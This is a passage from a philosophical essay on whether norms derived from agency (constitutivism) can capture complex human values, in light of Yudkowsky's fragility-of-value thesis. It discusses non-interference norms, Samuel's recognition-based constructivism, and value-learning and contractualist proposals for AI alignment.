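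His general argument for incompressibility is that most long strings of data have no short description. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so only about one in 10<sup>24</sup> of all possible 1,000-byte strings could be shortened by ten bytes without loss. But this applies to random strings, and human values aren't random. A short program can print a million digits of pi, even though they look random. The argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a short principle, but it doesn't show that every such principle fails.

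Evolution provides a better reason. Natural selection gave our ancestors many separate desires and emotions rather than the single goal of leaving descendants, and people now pursue the objects of those desires and emotions for their own sake. Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. Any efficient agent would explore its options to some extent, but most would explore only as long as it helped them achieve their goals, then repeat the best option they had found. Humans want continual novelty even when it serves no further purpose.

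He contrasts values with knowledge, which he thinks does have a simple core. An agent learns about the world by preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, which is why creatures that evolved to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes could later discover general relativity. If values have no such core, a mind that gets some moral questions right may still get others badly wrong. A constitutivist who hopes to derive all of ethics from agency has to deny that values lack a simple core, but a more modest one can accept it, since a few universal norms could exist alongside many accidental values.

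One objection is that the details of human values matter less than their purpose. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue judged positions by thousands of features, but programmers who lost the list could have written another because they knew the purpose was to win. If the purpose of human values were reproduction, their details would be replaceable in the same way. But people don't regard friendship as a means of reproduction, and most would want to keep it even if it no longer helped them reproduce.

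Another objection, about boredom, comes from a commenter on a LessWrong page announcing Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. The commenter points out that an agent that explored only as a means to something else would still have a lot to explore. Learning how to expand through a galaxy, for example, would take a very long time. The commenter is probably right that such a future would be less monotonous than Yudkowsky suggests. But the agent would be solving engineering problems, and it would have no reason to tell stories or play games unless they helped it reach its goals.

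### How much a small error costs

Yudkowsky illustrates the fragility of human value by removing one value at a time. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay its single best experience forever. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery and love, but didn't care whether it discovered or loved anything, would live in an illusion. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this last case is possible.

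Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) do something similar with moral theories in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They imagine an all-powerful "Golem Genie" that gives you fifty years to choose moral principles, then enforces them exactly as stated, throughout the universe and for ever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one moment. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. If you tell it to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it may rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, because their present desires conflict and are harder to satisfy.

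These examples show that leaving something out can be fatal when the agent is powerful enough and cares about nothing else. They don't show that every error is fatal. The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once someone has defined them completely, and fragile only while being defined. Let U measure how good an outcome is by human standards, and suppose that an AI maximises U + W, where W is some alien value that always lies between 0 and 1. Then:

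1. Let the best outcome available have a U of 100. Its total is at least 100, because W is never negative.
2. The AI picks the outcome with the highest total, so the total of whatever it picks is also at least 100.
3. At most 1 of this total comes from W, so the outcome has a U of at least 99.

Adding a small alien value therefore does very little harm, whereas dropping a human value can destroy almost everything of value. Adding a norm of agency to a complete set of human values would be similarly harmless if an agent gave it little weight. But constitutivists who want agency to replace the rest of ethics are proposing a change that leaves out most of the description of human values.

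A comment on the same post adds that a civilisation can produce a lot of something without aiming to, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide. Friendship and art might likewise be by-products of a civilisation with other goals. But a by-product lasts only until someone finds a more efficient way to reach the goal without it, and a superintelligence would be good at finding one.

People also differ in how much they value novelty, honesty or freedom, yet hardly anyone thinks a future controlled by their neighbours would be worthless. This suggests that moderate differences in emphasis are usually tolerable, at least among people who share most of their values and can't remake the universe. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that losing some single values would be enough to make the future worthless.

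### What goes in and what comes out

The constitutivist derivations look rather thin beside Frankena's list, even if every one of them works.

| Theory | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Street | A being that takes some things to be reasons | Means-end consistency and coherence |
| Velleman | A being whose every action aims at self-understanding | Reason to do what makes sense, with some pressure towards shared and honest ways of living |
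| Katsafanas | A reflective being moved by drives | Reason to seek resistance and to act in ways one would approve of with full knowledge of one's motives |
| Korsgaard | A reflective being that has to unify itself, and reasons that are public | The moral law, including respect for everyone's humanity |
| Gewirth | A being that acts for purposes, and a step from needs to rights | Every agent's right to freedom and well-being |
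| Smith | A being that knows the world and realises its desires, and the requirement that an ideal agent's success not be a fluke | Reasons to help agents have these capacities and not to interfere with them, and otherwise to do as one likes |

Nothing in the last column mentions beauty or humour. Street's theory permits both, along with Caligula's cruelty. Korsgaard, Gewirth and Smith exclude his cruelty, but only by relying on a disputed premise, much as we would expect from Evan Tiffany's dilemma about thin and thick agency. Their norms all govern how an agent should treat others who have ends of their own, without specifying what those ends should be.

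### An illustration in bits

To get a rough idea of how much detail is missing, suppose that describing human values means answering twenty independent questions, each with four equally likely answers. Real values don't divide up so neatly. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers, so each question takes two bits and all twenty take 40.

Now suppose that norms of agency exclude one of the four answers to each of ten questions and don't bear on the other ten. Each exclusion settles log<sub>2</sub>(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, so the norms settle about 4 bits out of 40. Of roughly 1.1 trillion possible sets of answers, about 62 billion remain. A mind that knew only these norms could not tell which of those sets was ours.

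But bits don't measure importance, because the excluded answers may be the worst. For example, we might treat strangers by befriending them, trading with them, ignoring them or torturing them for fun. Most people would care far more about excluding torture than about settling which of the other answers is best.

If an answer scores 1 when it matches human values, −10 when it is one of the ten excluded answers, and 0 otherwise, a mind that chose at random would score −20 on average. A mind that chose at random from the answers the norms permit would average about 5.8 out of a possible 20, so the four bits of information in the norms would turn a catastrophe into a mediocre result.

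This scoring assumes that a good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. If instead a single wrong answer makes the whole future worthless, the norms raise the chance of success from one in 1.1 trillion to one in 62 billion, which is still negligible. Yudkowsky's view lies between these cases, since he thinks that only some errors are fatal. If he is right, we need to know whether the norms cover the questions on which an error would be fatal. A norm against interference covers torture, but no norm in the table forbids a mind from spending eternity repeating one experience.

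### Protecting values by referring to them

The best reply for constitutivism is that a norm can protect human values without containing them. If a postal service has a short rule to deliver every letter unopened, the rule protects the text of every letter, however long or peculiar, without containing any of it. Similarly, a duty not to interfere with people can be short and still protect whatever they care about, whether that is cricket, prayer or growing tomatoes, because the people supply the detail.

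This is compatible with the complexity of value. Yudkowsky defines the thesis as a claim about AI systems that have to work without further information from humans, and says only that there is no "simple and non-meta solution". A norm that refers to what people value is a meta solution. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The goal takes one sentence to state, however much the envelope contains. Even before opening the envelope, the AI would have some reason to be careful, since it could guess that the writer didn't want it to hurt anyone.

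The norm's effect depends on whether it limits what an agent may do or sets a quantity to optimise. A Golem Genie told to minimise interference in the universe might kill everyone, because nobody can interfere with the dead. If it were instead told never to interfere with anyone itself, it could comply by doing nothing. It also couldn't rewire people to want to lie on the ground, because that would clearly be interference. The limit therefore avoids several of the disasters that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, without anyone having to list them.

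One weakness of such a norm is that it needs people to refer to. The postal rule protects no letters if nobody writes any, and a duty not to interfere does nothing for human values if humanity dies out without interference. That duty wouldn't give any surviving agents a reason to keep our music or bring back people who might enjoy it.

The norm also gives humans no special status. If a paperclip maximiser is an agent, other agents have the same duty not to interfere with it as with us. If it made eight trillion copies of itself, and each counted as a separate agent, dividing resources equally among agents would leave the roughly eight billion humans with about 0.1% of the resources.

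How bad that would be depends on one's view of value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value of the best achievable future, and that many impressive futures would fall far short. By its definition, the best future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. A thousandth of the Milky Way would still include around 100 million stars. Someone who would rather have those stars for certain than take the coin toss doesn't think the best future is more than twice as good. So protection by reference could preserve most of what that person cares about, even if it preserved very little on a view that counts every star equally.

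Conflicts are a further difficulty. One agent wants to count the sand on a beach and another wants to build a hotel there, and each will get in the other's way. Smith's reasons to help and not to interfere don't come with exact weights, so they may not settle which agent should give way. Weights are a problem even within a single life. Petersen discusses Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. In Petersen's simplified version, Raiffa scores each university out of ten:

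| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. Both sets of weights are coherent, and telling everybody not to interfere with Raiffa doesn't help him choose.

Finally, a norm of this kind doesn't tell a new mind what to love. An artificial agent whose only values were to help others and leave them alone would treat us well, but it would have nothing of its own to do once we no longer needed help. In a world of such agents without any people, no agent would have a project for the others to respect, so Yudkowsky's complaint that the future would be empty applies fully.

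A short norm against interference also leaves open what counts as interference. A friend who talks someone out of a bad marriage doesn't seem to interfere with her in the relevant sense, but a con man who talks her into one does. To tell the difference, an agent needs to know a lot about friendship, honesty and what she would later think of each conversation. Applying the norm therefore brings back some of the complexity it was supposed to avoid.

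### Agents who need one another

Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, tries to derive more from agency by including other people in his account of it. He thinks a theory of morality can fail in two ways. If moral facts have nothing to do with what makes us agents, it is a mystery why they matter to us. Constitutivism avoids this problem but risks another. If all my duties come from my relationship with myself, other people are only occasions for those duties. A man who has promised himself to smile at strangers breaks his promise when he scowls at one, but he hasn't wronged the stranger, except perhaps by being rude.

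Samuel suspects that Korsgaard's theory turns every duty into something like this promise, because other people have authority over an agent only if she grants it to them. He compares the agent to a president who appoints an official to oversee the president. The arrangement works until the official gives an unwelcome order, because the president can then withdraw the official's authority.

His alternative, drawn from the German philosophers J. G. Fichte and Hegel, is that nobody can be an agent alone. On this view, people learn to step back from their desires because others challenge them. To recognise someone in the relevant sense is to treat her as having a say in what matters. If I regard you as a good judge of what is holy and see you handling an unfamiliar object with great care, I will be at least somewhat inclined to treat it as holy too. The recognition must also be mutual. If two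 friends notice each other across a park but neither realises the other has noticed her, each has recognised the other, but they lack the shared awareness Samuel has in mind.

One way to get norms out of this is to deduce them, as Stephen Darwall does when he argues that people who hold one another accountable are thereby committed to everyone's equal dignity. Samuel has some sympathy with this approach but worries that it invites the charge of emptiness that Hegel made against Kant. He prefers to say that agency develops into particular forms, as the capacity for language develops into English or Mandarin. The capacity doesn't determine which language a child will speak, but the child has to speak some particular language. In the same way, people always recognise one another as something in particular, such as friends, colleagues or fellow citizens, and these practices settle what they owe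 one another.

Samuel's clearest example is a courtroom. Someone who runs in from the street to the stand and describes what she saw isn't a witness, even if every word is true, because nobody has called her to testify. The court's rules determine who is a witness, and no one could work them out from the nature of agency. He thinks that even being a person, with claims on everybody else, is a status that religious and civic communities developed over time and are still developing.

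This account provides far more detail than the derivations in the table, and it explains how parochial values can have real authority. Camille owes something to her pupils because she takes part in a practice of teaching that she and they recognise. But the detail comes from history, because agency requires only some form of mutual recognition. In the illustration above, society would therefore have to supply most of the other 36 bits.

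Societies can supply the details of people's values badly, as Samuel more or less admits. His view will look conservative to people who find their society oppressive, because it offers no standpoint outside history from which to reject that society as a whole. They can still criticise it from within, for example by pointing out that it treats the same people as equals in church and as inferiors in court. It is also doubtful that every agent needs recognition, since a planner that had never met another mind could pursue a goal very effectively.

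### Learning from people, singly or together

If most of the detail has to come from people, an agent that lacks it must learn it from them. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends that AI systems learn and inherit human values in detail, then use them as the basis for further reflection. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly recommend theories that start from people's preferences and idealise them.

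Petersen explains why reasoning alone can't replace this step. He suspects that seeking coherence is necessary for being an intelligent agent, which is close to Street's view of valuing. But an agent can't seek pure coherence, because it needs something to make coherent, such as a desire for food or for pictures of paperclips. He suggests giving a machine many simple signals of what we care about and letting it look for what best explains them. If it went only by smiles, it might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. If it also had to explain laughter, contented sighs, what people say about their lives and the absence of coercion, it might have to work out what happiness is. He admits that nobody knows the right mixture of signals, and that with a superintelligence we might get only one attempt.

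Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what an individual values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours may want connection and be getting very little of it. Written principles aren't enough either, because a word such as "fairness" doesn't alone settle how to apply it in a new situation. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent why a person values something and how her values support one another. For example, a system that is asked about health might learn that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

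Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model of values to a grammar. It would limit what can count as a value, but leave people to decide which values to hold. Samuel's account divides the roles of agency and society in a somewhat similar way. The hard part is separating values from addictions and passing fads without simply excluding whatever the designers dislike. Katsafanas's idea of stable approval might help, even if not every agent aims at it. If a woman would stop approving of her scrolling once she understood what kept her doing it, that is some evidence that it isn't one of her values. But the test wouldn't supply the values that pass it, and Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

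Learning what each person values doesn't settle what to do when people disagree. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems approximate the agreement that the people affected would reach if they could bargain under ideal conditions. Since working this out in full is usually too expensive, a system would often rely on shortcuts, such as following an established rule or asking what would happen if everyone did the same. One way to define the ideal agreement is to choose the arrangement x that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

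Δu<sub>1</sub>(x) × Δu<sub>2</sub>(x) × … × Δu<sub>N</sub>(x)

Here Δu<sub>i</sub>(x) is how much better off person i would be under arrangement x than with no agreement. Suppose that one arrangement gives two people gains of 4 each, and another gives them 9 and 1. The rule selects the first because the product of its gains is 16 rather than 9, although the second has the larger total. The rule therefore settles a conflict that a bare duty of non-interference would leave open. But economists have other definitions of a fair bargain, which can favour different arrangements, and we can't tell from the idea of an agent which to use.

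The formula also depends on what would happen without an agreement. If Caligula would otherwise torture his victims, he gains from a bargain only if they compensate him for stopping. Levine and colleagues would exclude such a bargain because they require agreements to be free of coercion, deception and manipulation. This requirement is very close to Smith's reason not to interfere. The bargainers have to supply nearly all the values, but a norm that may follow from agency would prevent Caligula from demanding compensation for leaving the others unharmed.
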